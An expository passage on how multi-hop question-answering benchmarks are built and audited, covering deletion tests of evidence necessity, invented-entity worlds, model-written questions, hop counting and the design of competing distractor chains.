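Suppose a model answers three questions as follows.

| Question | With the full text | Deletions that make the answer wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the college where the designer of the Larkspur lighthouse studied? | Right | 2 of 3 | 2/3 |
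| In which country is the city where the violinist Odile Marsh was born? | Right | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Which instrument did Pell Arden's teacher play? | Wrong | Not counted | – |

In the lighthouse text, deleting the sentence about where Corvo studied leaves only the path to Ruth Okafor, and the model gives her name. Deleting the sentence about Marchetti has the same effect. But if the sentence about who designed the lighthouse is deleted, the model still answers "Dov Marchetti", because Corvo is the only person in the text who studied anywhere. The Quenby College distractors make the second hop necessary, but not the first. If the text included a second person who had studied at Quenby College, the model would have to guess between that person and Corvo when the designer sentence was missing.

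The gold evidence for the second question is that Marsh was born in Lyon and that Lyon is in France. The model can answer without the second fact because it learned that fact in training, and without the first because France is the only country in the text.

The BNR is (2/3 + 0) / 2, or 33%. Pooling all five deletions would give 2/5, or 40%, because the longer question would count for more. The calculation leaves out the third question because the model's answer was already wrong. If such questions counted, a model that got everything wrong would appear to need every piece of evidence.

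### Why a control deletion is needed

An answer can turn wrong after a deletion for reasons unrelated to the missing fact. The text is shorter, a passage may no longer lead smoothly into the next, and some models give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. Tao and colleagues therefore run a control that deletes about the same amount of background text instead of gold evidence. On MuSiQue, the two deletions differ in length by at most five tokens or 5%, whichever is larger.

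Of the MuSiQue answers that were correct at first, 73% to 76% stayed correct after a gold paragraph was deleted, depending on the model. After the control deletion, 97% to 98% stayed correct. Roughly a tenth of the failures after gold deletions might therefore have happened anyway. The BNR formula doesn't include the control, so readers have to compare the two figures themselves. The control also matches the gold deletion only in length, because it may remove text from several places, whereas the gold evidence comes from one paragraph.

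### The audit of five benchmarks

Tao and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 790 MuSiQue questions and 300 questions from each of four other benchmarks. FalseCoTQA adds false chains of reasoning to MuSiQue questions, and Plausible Distractors gives HotpotQA questions extra paragraphs that form a false chain. All the tests kept these false chains in the text. The figures are percentages averaged over the three models.

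| Benchmark | BNR | Accuracy with the full text | Accuracy with a control deletion | Accuracy with one piece of gold evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |

The accuracy columns cover all questions, while the BNR covers only those answered correctly with the full text, so the BNR can't be calculated from the other columns. Some answers that were wrong with the full text also became right after a deletion.

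On all five benchmarks, correct answers usually stayed correct after gold evidence was deleted. MuSiQue did better than the other two standard datasets, but its BNR was still only 27.4% despite its filters.

Accuracy does not predict these differences well. The models answered 87.8% of Plausible Distractors questions and 88.6% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly, yet BNR was almost three times as high on Plausible Distractors. HotpotQA was harder than either and had the lowest BNR of all. These gaps are large, though small ones would mean little because the samples contain different questions.

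A lower score therefore does not prove that a benchmark tests whether models join facts. Suppose someone corrupted the answer key for every fifth 2WikiMultiHopQA question, chosen at random. Accuracy would fall from 89% to about 71%, but the BNR would stay at about 17%, because the questions still marked correct would need no more evidence than before. Obscure wording or extra padding could also lower accuracy without making any hop more necessary. Designers who add distractors and report only the drop in accuracy have not ruled out such causes.

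A benchmark can also have a high BNR without low accuracy. When Tao and colleagues rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions with invented entities and competing paths, the average BNR rose to 94.4%, while the three models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of them correctly.

### How to read a BNR

A useful baseline is a model that reads only the passage containing the answer and uses no memorized facts. Its answer becomes wrong whenever that passage is deleted, and only then. Its BNR is 50% on two-hop questions, 33% on three-hop questions and 25% on four-hop questions. The MuSiQue sample has 430, 244 and 116 questions of these lengths, so the model's BNR on the whole sample would be about 41%.

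The three models averaged 27.4%. They must often have answered correctly even when the passage with the answer had been removed, either from memory or because another passage mentioned it. The 48.9% on Plausible Distractors, where questions have two hops, is close to the one-passage reader's 50%. The average can't show whether the models needed both passages for half the questions or only the answer passage for nearly all of them. Separate figures for the first and last hops would distinguish these cases.

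A model can also have a low BNR even when it combines facts. One MuSiQue question asks which currency is used where Billy Giles died. The intended hops go from Giles to Belfast, then to Northern Ireland, then to the pound sterling. A model that reads where Giles died can supply the other two facts from memory. It has then combined several facts, but only one of the three deletions would make its answer wrong. The DiRe test has the same limitation, and using invented entities largely removes it.

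Even a BNR of 100% shows only that correct answers depend on the evidence. Tao and colleagues note that it doesn't show the model's internal steps. A model could need all three lighthouse sentences and still start with the two people who run colleges and work backwards.

The result also depends on how the test is run:

- **The model.** On FalseCoTQA, the BNR was 39.3% for Qwen and 46.4% for DeepSeek. A model with a better memory can have a lower BNR on the same questions.
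- **The unit deleted.** For MuSiQue, Tao and colleagues removed a whole gold paragraph. For HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, they removed only the supporting sentences from one article, and the sentences left behind may contain clues. This could account for part of the difference between the datasets.
- **The judge.** A language model marked answers as correct, partial or incorrect, and only "correct" counted. A partly correct answer after a deletion therefore raised the BNR.
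- **The instructions.** The prompt asked for the answer and nothing else. If it had invited models to point out missing information, more of them might have declined to guess, and the BNR would probably have been higher.

The unit matters most when the source text is long. Tao and colleagues also tested 81 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that links its questions to Wikipedia articles but doesn't mark the hops, so a model had to infer the chain and quote a supporting passage for each step. Accuracy was about 98%, and the BNR was only 6.6% to 8.1%. Recall from memory may explain much of the low BNR, but a long article can also repeat a fact in different words, so removing one passage doesn't always remove the fact.

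The BNR counts only questions the model initially answered correctly, so it can be based on a small and unusual group. On a long-document benchmark that Tao and colleagues built, Qwen had a BNR of 96.5% but answered only 27% of the 216 questions correctly. Its BNR therefore covers about 58 questions and excludes those that were too hard for Qwen.

This selection can also distort comparisons between two versions of a benchmark. Tao and colleagues checked for this in their rebuilt MuSiQue by keeping only the questions a model answered correctly in both versions. The BNR still rose by 67 to 70 points, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the increase.

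### Deleting text at random

A BNR requires someone to mark the gold evidence first. Tao and colleagues also tried a rougher check that needs no marked evidence. They removed a continuous block equal to 20% of the text, did this three times at random positions, and counted how many correct answers stayed correct under all three deletions.

If an answer needs one specific place in the text, each deletion has a 20% chance of removing it, and the chance that it survives all three deletions is 0.8³, or 51%. If the answer needs two facts that are far apart, the chance that both survive falls to about 0.6³, or 22%, because each deletion could hit either one.

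On 100 questions from LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test on long documents, 75.3% of the answers that DeepSeek got right with the full text stayed right after all three deletions. The figure was 81.7% for Gemini and 75.4% for Qwen. Lucky guesses don't fully explain these rates. With four options, a model that has lost the crucial passage still guesses correctly a quarter of the time, which raises the expected rate for questions that depend on a single place in the text to 0.85³, or 61%. This is still well below the observed rates, so many of the questions must have been answerable from more than one place in the text, or without it.

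When text was removed, average accuracy fell by less than three points, partly because some wrong answers became right and offset some right answers that became wrong. Average accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how many answers changed.

Long texts don't always give this result. On Loong, a benchmark whose questions draw on several documents, the same deletions lowered the models' scores by 17 to 22 points, from about 80. This suggests much more of the text mattered. But deleting a random block can remove several facts at once, so the check can't show which hops the models needed.

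## Generating the chain and setting the hop count

Deletion tests detect unnecessary hops in finished questions, but a designer who controls the facts can prevent some of them while a program is building the question. The program uses a graph in which entities are points and each fact is an arrow from one entity to another, labelled with a relation such as "studied at". A three-hop question follows three consecutive arrows.

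### The procedure

For the lighthouse question, the program picks three relations ("designed by", "studied at" and "run by") and a starting entity, the Larkspur lighthouse. It follows the arrows to Ines Corvo, Tellmouth College and Dov Marchetti. The question it writes names only the starting entity and replaces each bridge entity with a description. "Tellmouth College" becomes "the college where Ines Corvo studied", and "Ines Corvo" becomes "the designer of the Larkspur lighthouse".

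In pseudocode, for any number of hops *k*:

```
make_question(facts, k):
    choose relations r[1] ... r[k] and a starting entity e[0]
    for i = 1 to k:
        found = every x such that (e[i-1], r[i], x) is in facts
        if found is not exactly one new entity: start again
        e[i] = that entity
    gold = the k facts used
    question = wording of r[1] ... r[k], starting from e[0]
    if question names any of e[1] ... e[k-1]: start again
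    for each fact g in gold:
        if solve(question, facts without g) = e[k]: start again
    return question, e[k], gold
```

The "exactly one" rule prevents a second correct answer. If Corvo had studied at both colleges, Ruth Okafor would be as good an answer as Marchetti. The word "new" rules out loops, such as a path from a person to their college and back to the same person.

The last loop checks for a shorter or alternative path. It deletes each gold fact in turn and runs a solver, a program that applies any general rules (for example, that a mother's mother is a grandmother) to the remaining facts. If the text also stated that Marchetti ran the college where the lighthouse's designer studied, the solver would still reach his name after a deletion, and the loop would discard the question.

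However, a solver only deduces, while a language model might guess "Dov Marchetti" because he is the only person in the text who runs a college. Preventing that guess requires adding other plausible answers to the text, but these distractors can create a second correct answer. The checks therefore have to run again on the complete text, including the distractors, which HotpotQA did not do.

### Templates, invented worlds and model-written questions

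Designers get their facts and wording in three main ways, which differ in how much a program can verify.

| | Templates | Invented worlds | Questions written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | Lists of relations and entities | A graph of invented or renamed entities | Existing documents |
| Hop count | Fixed in advance | Length or shape of a path in the graph | Requested, then checked |
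| Answer key | Computed | Computed | Written by the model |
| Main weakness | Repetitive wording | Plain text, or errors if a model writes the text | Unknown shortcuts elsewhere in the documents |

Templates give the most direct control, because adding a hop only means adding another sentence pattern. They can use real facts as well as invented ones. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asks questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The atomic number is 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, Roger Martin du Gard. With real facts a designer can't rely on a solver to find every shortcut, so Greenblatt chose the templates by these rules:

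- Each template has many possible answers, at the bridges as well as at the end. Always giving the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time.
- The linked facts have little to do with each other, so a model is unlikely to have met the combination in training.
- Each hop needs a real look-up. "The 17th US president" is such a common way of introducing Andrew Johnson that a model hardly has to work out who it means.
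- No question uses the same kind of template twice, which rules out asking for the element whose atomic number is the atomic number of oxygen.

Because PhantomWiki's logic program finds every correct answer, the generator can drop the "exactly one" rule and allow a hop to branch. To name the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching, a model must find everyone with that hobby, all their friends, and all those friends' nephews. If two people like birdwatching and each has three friends, the model must check up to six sets of nephews.

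The same generator can produce stricter chains. For their training data, Kabra and colleagues allowed only immediate family and friend relations and removed "how many" questions, which require counting as well as joining facts. With these restrictions, a question of difficulty *d* follows a chain through *d* articles. They made worlds of 25 people, with questions of difficulty 1 to 9.

### Why designers invent or rename entities

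If a model already knows that Lyon is in France, it can still use that fact after a designer deletes it from the text. *FondueQA* (Frey, 2026) put each fact that a question needs in one designated document, then withheld documents. Models filled the gaps from memory more successfully when the missing facts concerned popular entities. A benchmark about celebrities can therefore appear to need fewer hops than one with identical chains about obscure people.

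Memory is also an unreliable substitute for evidence in the text. Frey found that a model may recall a fact when asked for it alone but fail to use it when part of the evidence is missing. Plausible rival entities in the text made this worse, lowering exact match by up to 15 points. With real entities, a wrong answer can therefore mean that the model failed to join the facts, didn't remember one, or remembered it but used a rival entity instead.

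Invented entities remove most of this uncertainty, but when a model does badly in an invented world, it is unclear whether the chain is hard or the model lacks the background knowledge it normally relies on. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two versions of one world that share every fact and differ only in their names and dates.

They took a densely connected part of Wikidata, with about 161,000 facts, and had a language model rename its people, places and organisations. Careless renaming can leave clues to the original, as when Tokyo becomes "Torioka", which still suggests Japan. It can also produce nonsense, such as a school that was born in a person. Their program therefore keeps each entity's type, so that a river gets a name that sounds like a river's. It also keeps related names consistent. Vancouver becomes Metronis, so George Vancouver, after whom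 the city was named, becomes Altheon Metronis. The program shifts all dates by 39 years, which preserves their order and the gaps between them. It leaves out populations and heights because they can identify a renamed entity, as a height of 8,848 metres would identify Everest.

A language model then wrote an article for each entity from the renamed facts. Gu and colleagues produced the invented version first because a model writing about Austria may add facts about Vienna from its training, but has no such facts about an invented country. They then changed the names back to make the real version. Finally, they told a model that each invented page was a disguised real one, asked it to identify the original, and removed every page whose original it identified.

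The dataset has about 200 questions for each of six graph shapes, and each fact in a question comes from a different page. As in MuSiQue, a model writes single-hop questions and joins them without naming the bridge entities. The dataset cost $372 in model fees.

### What memorised knowledge adds

Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage as the score in the real world minus the score in the invented one:

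KA = *P*(real) − *P*(invented)

They tested GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two smaller models of 2025. Scores are F1.

| What the model gets | GPT-5-mini: real | Invented | KA | Gemini 2.0 Flash: real | Invented | KA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| Documents from one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Documents from repeated searches between reasoning steps | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
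| All the gold documents plus distractors, ten in total | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

Without any text, memory added about 20 points in the real world, and scores in the invented world were near zero, which confirms that the renaming worked. With all the text supplied, the real-world advantage reversed slightly. Gu and colleagues suggest that memory interferes with reading in the real world.

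In between, much of the real world's advantage came from searching. After one search, the top five results contained 56% of the gold documents in the real world and 45% in the invented one. So if the model has to find the text itself, a low score on an invented world partly reflects the performance of the search program.

The last row shows that unfamiliar names didn't make the questions harder, which is reassuring for a test that supplies the text. The models may still have used their memory in the real world, because it could have supplied some answers and caused errors on others, with little effect on the average.

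Faults in the data may also contribute to the negative gap. One published example from the real-named version asks when the historian Jules Michelet began living in "Arathon", which looks like an invented name that the program failed to change back. Another asks about a German emperor "whose godparent is" Princess Margaret of Connaught. William I was 84 when she was born, so the question has presumably reversed a fact about *her* godparent. A researcher inspected 30 question pairs and found no faults, but two of the paper's six examples contain these errors. There is stronger evidence that the articles are accurate. Two researchers compared 798 facts with the articles and found no contradictions, and the articles included 98.8% of the facts they were meant to. A question can be worded wrongly even when its computed chain is sound, so a generator that uses a model for the wording has to check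 that step separately.

### Questions that a model writes from documents

Invented worlds contain only the relations that someone put in a graph. A language model can instead read ordinary documents and write questions about whatever it finds. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HopWeaver*, do this without a graph or any human writers:

1. A model reads a randomly chosen document, picks a bridge entity and writes a search query about it.
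2. A search program looks for documents that match the query but add something new.
3. The model writes one question whose answer is the bridge entity and another that starts from that entity, then merges the two without naming it.
4. If the merged question is flawed or has a shortcut, the program rejects the second document and tries the next one.
5. A final check accepts the question, edits it, rewrites it or throws it out.

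Finding the second document is the hard part, because an ordinary search tends to return text that repeats the first. Shen and colleagues score each candidate *d* by

Score(*d*) = λ₁ sim(*q*, *d*) − λ₂ sim(*d*, source) − λ₃ max sim(*d*, documents already chosen)

where *q* is the query, sim measures similarity and the λ values set the balance. The formula rewards relevance and penalises repetition. They also trained a ranking model on records of which documents had led to a usable question.

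One of their example questions is who directed the film in which Tom Hanks plays Chuck Noland. The intended path goes from an article on Hanks to *Cast Away*, then to Robert Zemeckis. But an article on *Cast Away* is likely to name both the character and the director, and if it does, that article alone is enough to answer the question. A program with access to every fact in the collection could detect this, but a model that judges a pair of excerpts may not, especially if the excerpt from the *Cast Away* article leaves out the sentence about Noland.

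Shen and colleagues report that their questions match or exceed human-written datasets in quality, based mainly on judgments by language models, whose rankings agreed with people's in 94% of comparisons. They also test whether models do better with the supporting documents than with the question alone. This test shows that the questions need some text, but not that they need more than one document, because a question answerable from one document would show the same improvement.

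*NovelHopQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write questions about 83 novels. Each chain starts with a keyword central to the book, such as a character, and a paragraph that contains it. GPT-4o writes a question about that paragraph. For each further hop, the program adds a paragraph that contains both the original keyword and a new, related one, and GPT-4o writes a new question meant to draw on all the paragraphs so far.

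This gives natural prose and coherent stories but less control over the chain. Every paragraph mentions the original keyword, so a reader can find all the evidence by searching for it, without working out any bridge entity. GPT-4o also rewrites the question each time, so a four-hop question isn't a three-hop question with one more step. Ten students judged that about 95% of the questions needed exactly the intended number of steps. This is useful evidence, but people can easily overlook a shortcut that a deletion test would reveal.

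### How errors should add up

Trivedi and colleagues' rule is that a model completes *k* independent hops with probability *p*^*k*, where *p* is its success rate on each hop. A model that is right 98% of the time on each hop should therefore complete four hops 92% of the time (0.98⁴) and ten hops 82% of the time. If the hops have different success rates, the probability of completing them all is the product of those rates.

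Whether errors on different hops are independent makes only a limited difference here. If each of four hops fails 2% of the time, the chain fails at most 8% of the time. If all the errors fall on the same questions, it fails only 2% of the time. Completion therefore lies between 92% and 98%. A model that scores well below 92% must be failing hops more often inside the chain than it did when they were tested separately.

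Scores above the prediction are common too. On NovelHopQA, seven models averaged 94.2% on one-hop questions when they saw only the gold paragraphs. The formula predicts 79% on four-hop questions, but they scored 93.2%. With 64,000-token excerpts, they scored 86.4% on one hop and 73.8% on four, where the formula predicts 56%.

Part of the reason is probably that the one-hop questions aren't the first steps of the four-hop ones. Some of the longer questions may not need every paragraph. A model can also reach the right answer through a wrong bridge, as when it picks the wrong city but the right country. For the long excerpts, Gupta and colleagues had also removed every question that any of the seven models missed when given only the gold paragraphs. The remaining questions tested whether those models could still answer correctly when the paragraphs were placed inside a novel. That is a reasonable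 test, but we can learn little from it about how errors build up along a chain.

### Answering without written steps

The formula fails most badly with direct answering, in which a model answers without writing out intermediate steps and so has to do all the hops internally. With chain of thought, the model writes those steps first, so it can write "Tellmouth College" and then read that text for the next hop.

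Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of Greenblatt's single-hop questions correctly. By the argument above, it should get at least 99% of two-hop questions right. It scored 96.8% on questions of two to four hops when allowed to reason first. But when it had to answer directly, it did worse on two-hop questions than the older Opus 4, whose best score was 31%.

Greenblatt also tried adding filler, a count from 1 to 300, after the question. The filler adds no information, but it gives the model more computation before it has to answer.

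| Direct answering | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. On four hops, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures may be inflated because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, and estimated a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the results.

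The models had to recall all these facts from memory. In another test, Greenblatt put a table for each hop in the prompt, such as a list of years and Nobel winners, so that Opus 4.5 only had to match entries. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model got every two-hop and three-hop question right and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Recalling the facts had been harder than following the chain.

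How a model learned the facts also matters. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models learned invented facts through extra training. They recalled each fact perfectly, so *p* was 1, yet without written steps they did no better than chance on two-hop questions. This problem applies only to benchmarks that train invented facts into a model, and supplying the facts in the prompt avoids it.

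Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models from scratch to answer questions of two to four hops directly. The models could learn to do this, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops. The number of layers (successive stages of computation in the network) had to grow in proportion to the number of hops. Teaching the models easier questions first reduced the data they needed but didn't change the overall pattern.

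Larger models have since far exceeded the 2025 results on at least one such task. On the n-hop lookup test in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 63% when answering directly, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at ten hops. For a model like this, a long chain of plain look-ups no longer makes a question difficult, even without written steps.

### Why hop count is not a unit of difficulty

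Questions with the same number of hops can differ greatly in difficulty. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) reports results for direct answering on real facts, excluding questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text. The best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year.

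Which facts are easy also varies between models. When Greenblatt made a set of two-hop questions from facts that seemed better known, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at remembering award winners, who were missing from the easier set.

Difficulty also depends on how the facts connect. Without writing out any steps, Opus 4.5 could add two remembered numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, with 85.7% accuracy. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The two question sets used slightly different facts, but that is unlikely to explain drops of this size. A model can look up both numbers at the same time, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element.

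Even counting the hops requires a decision. The SynthWorlds question about the German emperor has the shape below, where each arrow is a fact:

```
painter  -> country  -> emperor -> war
princess -> relative -> emperor
```

The hop count for this question could be three (the arrows in the longest path), four (the single-hop questions the dataset splits it into) or five (the facts in the graph). Kabra and colleagues, who use the same dataset as a test, describe its questions as having two to six "hops and constraints". Greenblatt counts the rubidium question as two hops, leaving out the addition of 1900, which the model also has to do.

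A graph of accuracy against hop count is therefore hard to interpret if the longer questions also use different relations. SynthWorlds and MuSiQue both remove any short question that forms part of a longer one. This prevents overlap, but it also means that short and long questions use different facts. To measure the effect of one more hop, a designer would do better to keep such pairs. "Who runs the college where Ines Corvo studied?" and the full lighthouse question end with the same two hops, so if a model answers the shorter one correctly and gets the longer one wrong, the added hop is the likely cause.

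## Distractors that resemble the evidence

Designers add rival answers to the text so that a model can't just pick the only possible one. They surround each rival with enough detail that it is hard to dismiss.

Tao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented family. The question is, in effect, which museum displays the manuscript that Evan Hale's son wrote. In the text, Evan's son Liam wrote *Winter Letters*, which Harbor Museum displays. If the text mentions no other museum, the words "which museum" are enough to find the answer. So they add a second path, in which Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages* and West Museum displays it. Both museums now display a manuscript by a relative of Evan Hale, so finding the answer requires distinguishing his son from his nephew.

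That second path protects only one hop. A model still doesn't need to know that Liam *wrote* the manuscript, because the text links him to only one. Each hop needs a competing path of its own:

| Hop | Gold evidence | Competing path |
|---|---|---|
| From Evan Hale to his son | Liam Hale is Evan's son | Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which West Museum displays |
| From the son to the manuscript | Liam wrote *Winter Letters* | Liam translated another manuscript, which a third museum displays |
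| From the manuscript to the museum | Harbor Museum displays *Winter Letters* | A fourth museum restored *Winter Letters* |

The first two rows follow examples by Tao and colleagues, and the third is made up to match. The lighthouse text has only one such path, so a model could skip its first hop.

### Three kinds of likeness

A distractor can share words with the question. For example, "The Larkspur lighthouse was the work of a designer who loved college life" repeats much of the lighthouse question but contains no competing answer.

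A distractor can also resemble a single piece of evidence by using the same entity types and relation. "Ruth Okafor runs Quenby College" has the same form as the sentence about Dov Marchetti, so a model searching for someone who runs a college finds two people.

Finally, several distractors together can resemble the whole chain. For example, the distractors "Ines Corvo taught at Quenby College" and "Ruth Okafor runs Quenby College" link a person in the gold evidence to a wrong answer of the right type.

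Distractors worded like the question mattered most for the models of 2019, which were often misled by the paragraphs Jiang and Bansal added to HotpotQA. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested three language models that had not trained on HotpotQA on 2,000 of these altered questions. The added paragraphs did not lower F1, which stayed at 58.0 for Mixtral 8x7B and rose slightly for the two Llama 2 models, from 50.3 to 51.7 and from 53.9 to 54.6.

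This result doesn't isolate the effect of shared words, because a model can also reject the planted paragraphs for being odd, as with the technology company called "Valencia Street Circuit". It does show that a distractor that once fooled trained models can be useless a few years later.

### From random text to a complete competing path

We can rank distractors by the shortcuts they still allow. In the table below, the lighthouse text contains the three gold sentences and one type of distractor.

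| Type of distractor | Example | Shortcut that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | A page about tides | Only one person runs a college |
| Fact of the same type | Ruth Okafor runs Quenby College | Nothing connects Quenby College to Corvo or the lighthouse |
| Broken partial chain | Ines Corvo taught at Quenby College | The text doesn't say who runs Quenby College |
| Complete competing path | Both Quenby College sentences | None at the hop from Corvo to her college |

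The broken chain is a weaker distractor than it looks, because it mentions two colleges but names the person who runs only one of them. A model can find Marchetti by looking for someone who runs a college, without using the fact about where Corvo studied. Adding Okafor as the person who runs the other college removes this shortcut.

Designers don't always need the strongest type of distractor. For the training data in MAVEN, Gao and Marttinen mixed random documents with distractors written by a language model. Some of the generated distractors follow part of the gold chain, sharing its entities, relations or answer types, and then lead to a wrong conclusion. Gao and Marttinen wanted to teach models to discard misleading evidence, and a variety of distractors may be more useful for that than a text filled with only the strongest type.

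No experiment described here compares all four types on the same questions. The order is based mainly on the reasoning in the table, and the evidence for the last step, from separate facts to a connected path, is mixed.

### False chains in HotpotQA and MuSiQue

Bhuiya and colleagues built competing paths by changing one detail of a question. One HotpotQA question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a hockey team, played their home games. Their procedure was:

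1. Split the question in two: which arena was it, and how many people can it seat?
2. Change a detail, here "home" to "playoff".
3. Have GPT-4 write two paragraphs that answer the changed questions. In this case, the team plays its playoff games at Maple Leaf Arena, which holds 4,500 people.
4. Put the new paragraphs in place of ordinary distractors.

With the fake paragraphs, GPT-3.5's F1 fell from 77.2 to 52.7, and Llama-2-70B's fell from 67.7 to 53.2. Extra text can't explain these drops, because each question still came with ten paragraphs and the fake ones were slightly shorter than the originals (81 words on average, against 96).

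Bhuiya and colleagues then tested whether the fake paragraphs had to form a chain. For some questions, they took the two paragraphs from different false chains, so the arena named in the first did not appear in the second. The table shows the loss of F1 in points.

| Model | Fake paragraphs form a chain | Fake paragraphs are unconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 15 | 7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21 | 17 |
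| Llama-2-70B | 16 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24 | 25 |
| Longformer, trained on HotpotQA | 18 | 23 |

Llama-2-13B clearly did worse when the paragraphs were connected. For the two models below it in the table, the difference is three or four points, which means little because the two columns use different questions. GPT-3.5 did about equally badly either way. Judging by these figures, most of the harm seems to have come from individual facts that resembled the evidence, although Bhuiya and colleagues emphasise complete false chains.

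The four language models lost 8 to 16 points when every fake paragraph imitated only the last hop, and 12 to 24 points when the fakes imitated both hops. This fits the museum example, since a fake last hop is easier to reject when no other paragraph leads to it.

These distractors no longer make questions very hard. In the 2026 audit by Tao and colleagues, current models answered most of the Plausible Distractors questions correctly. But this benchmark had the highest BNR of the five, so the false chains made more of the evidence necessary even for models that usually answered correctly.

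FalseCoTQA (Serbanescu and colleagues, 2025) draws its false chains for MuSiQue questions from outside knowledge and leaves the gold evidence in place. It was the hardest of the five benchmarks in the audit, but its BNR was slightly below the easier Plausible Distractors'. DeepSeek's accuracy fell by seven points when Tao and colleagues removed only an ordinary distractor, so part of the measured dependence on gold evidence may be a general sensitivity to changes in the text.

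### CRiT-QA and its two scores

*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) combines competing paths with evidence that contradicts what models remember. It gives "Who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*?" as an example of a question answerable from memory. For questions like this, the method keeps the wording and the film's real name, but a language model rewrites the evidence so that a fictional company distributed the film and a fictional person founded that company.

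The model then writes one false chain for each hop. A three-hop question gets three false chains, which leave the correct path at the first, second and third hops respectively. The false chains use the same types of entities as the correct chain but different relations. Each new fact gets its own short paragraph.

Yun and colleagues tested the two changes in turn. The scores are exact match.

| Text supplied | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
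|---|---|---|
| Original gold paragraphs | 59.1 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten gold paragraphs | 50.9 | 24.8 |
| Rewritten gold paragraphs and distractors | 47.7 | 19.3 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

For both models, rewriting the evidence hurt performance more than adding the distractors did. Yun and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' difficulty in setting aside remembered facts. This is plausible, because the questions still name real films and people. In SynthWorlds, where everything had an invented name and nothing contradicted what the models remembered, they did no worse than on the real version. But the rewriting could also have introduced mistakes or awkward wording, and Yun and colleagues don't report a human check that would rule this out.

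The size of the distractor effect is also uncertain. Gemini scores 47.7 in the full setting in the comparison above, but 44.3 in the same setting in the paper's main table. That 3.5-point gap is larger than the 3.1 points by which the distractors appear to lower Gemini's score. Qwen has the same score in both tables.

The lower figure, 44.3, fits the rest of the paper better. Gemini scores 44.9 on two-hop questions, 45.1 on three-hop questions and 40.7 on four-hop questions, and no average of those scores can reach 47.7. If 44.3 is right and the other figures in the comparison stand, the distractors lower Gemini's score by 6.6 points, more than twice the drop implied by the comparison. With either figure, the scores don't show how many hops the models needed, because Yun and colleagues don't report a test that deletes one fact at a time.

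### How REALHOP builds competing paths

Tao and colleagues ran the most informative test of this question because they added the components separately. They rebuilt MuSiQue questions in four steps.

One method renames the entities in the question, the evidence and the answer. CRiT-QA keeps the names in the question, but this method changes them too, so that the new facts don't contradict anything the model learned in training. The old passages stay in the text as background, with the original names.

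**Splitting** replaces a direct statement with two that have to be combined. It is applied to at least half the hops, always including the last. For example, one statement might list *Winter Letters* as entry E7 of an exhibition catalogue, and another might give Harbor Museum as the place to see entry E7. The pair still counts as one hop.

**Competing paths** come in two versions. A "Strict" path differs from the question at one chosen hop and matches it everywhere else. If the chosen hop is authorship, the path keeps Liam, changes "wrote" to "translated", and then leads to the museum that displays the translated manuscript. A "Flexible" path may differ at a later hop instead, for example with a manuscript that a museum *stores* but doesn't display. A question is kept only if at least one complete Strict path remains for every hop.

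A language model turns the planned facts into sentences and adds them to existing passages. It is not allowed to say that a competing answer is wrong, because that would solve the problem for the reader.

### What the competing paths add

The comparison uses 73 MuSiQue questions, each tested with and without competing paths but with the same gold evidence. Figures are average percentages. The BNR covers only the three current models because the older ones answered too few questions correctly.

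| Version | Accuracy, six older models | Accuracy, three current models | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Renamed and split, no competing paths | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| With Flexible paths | 34.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| With Strict paths | 25.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| With both | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

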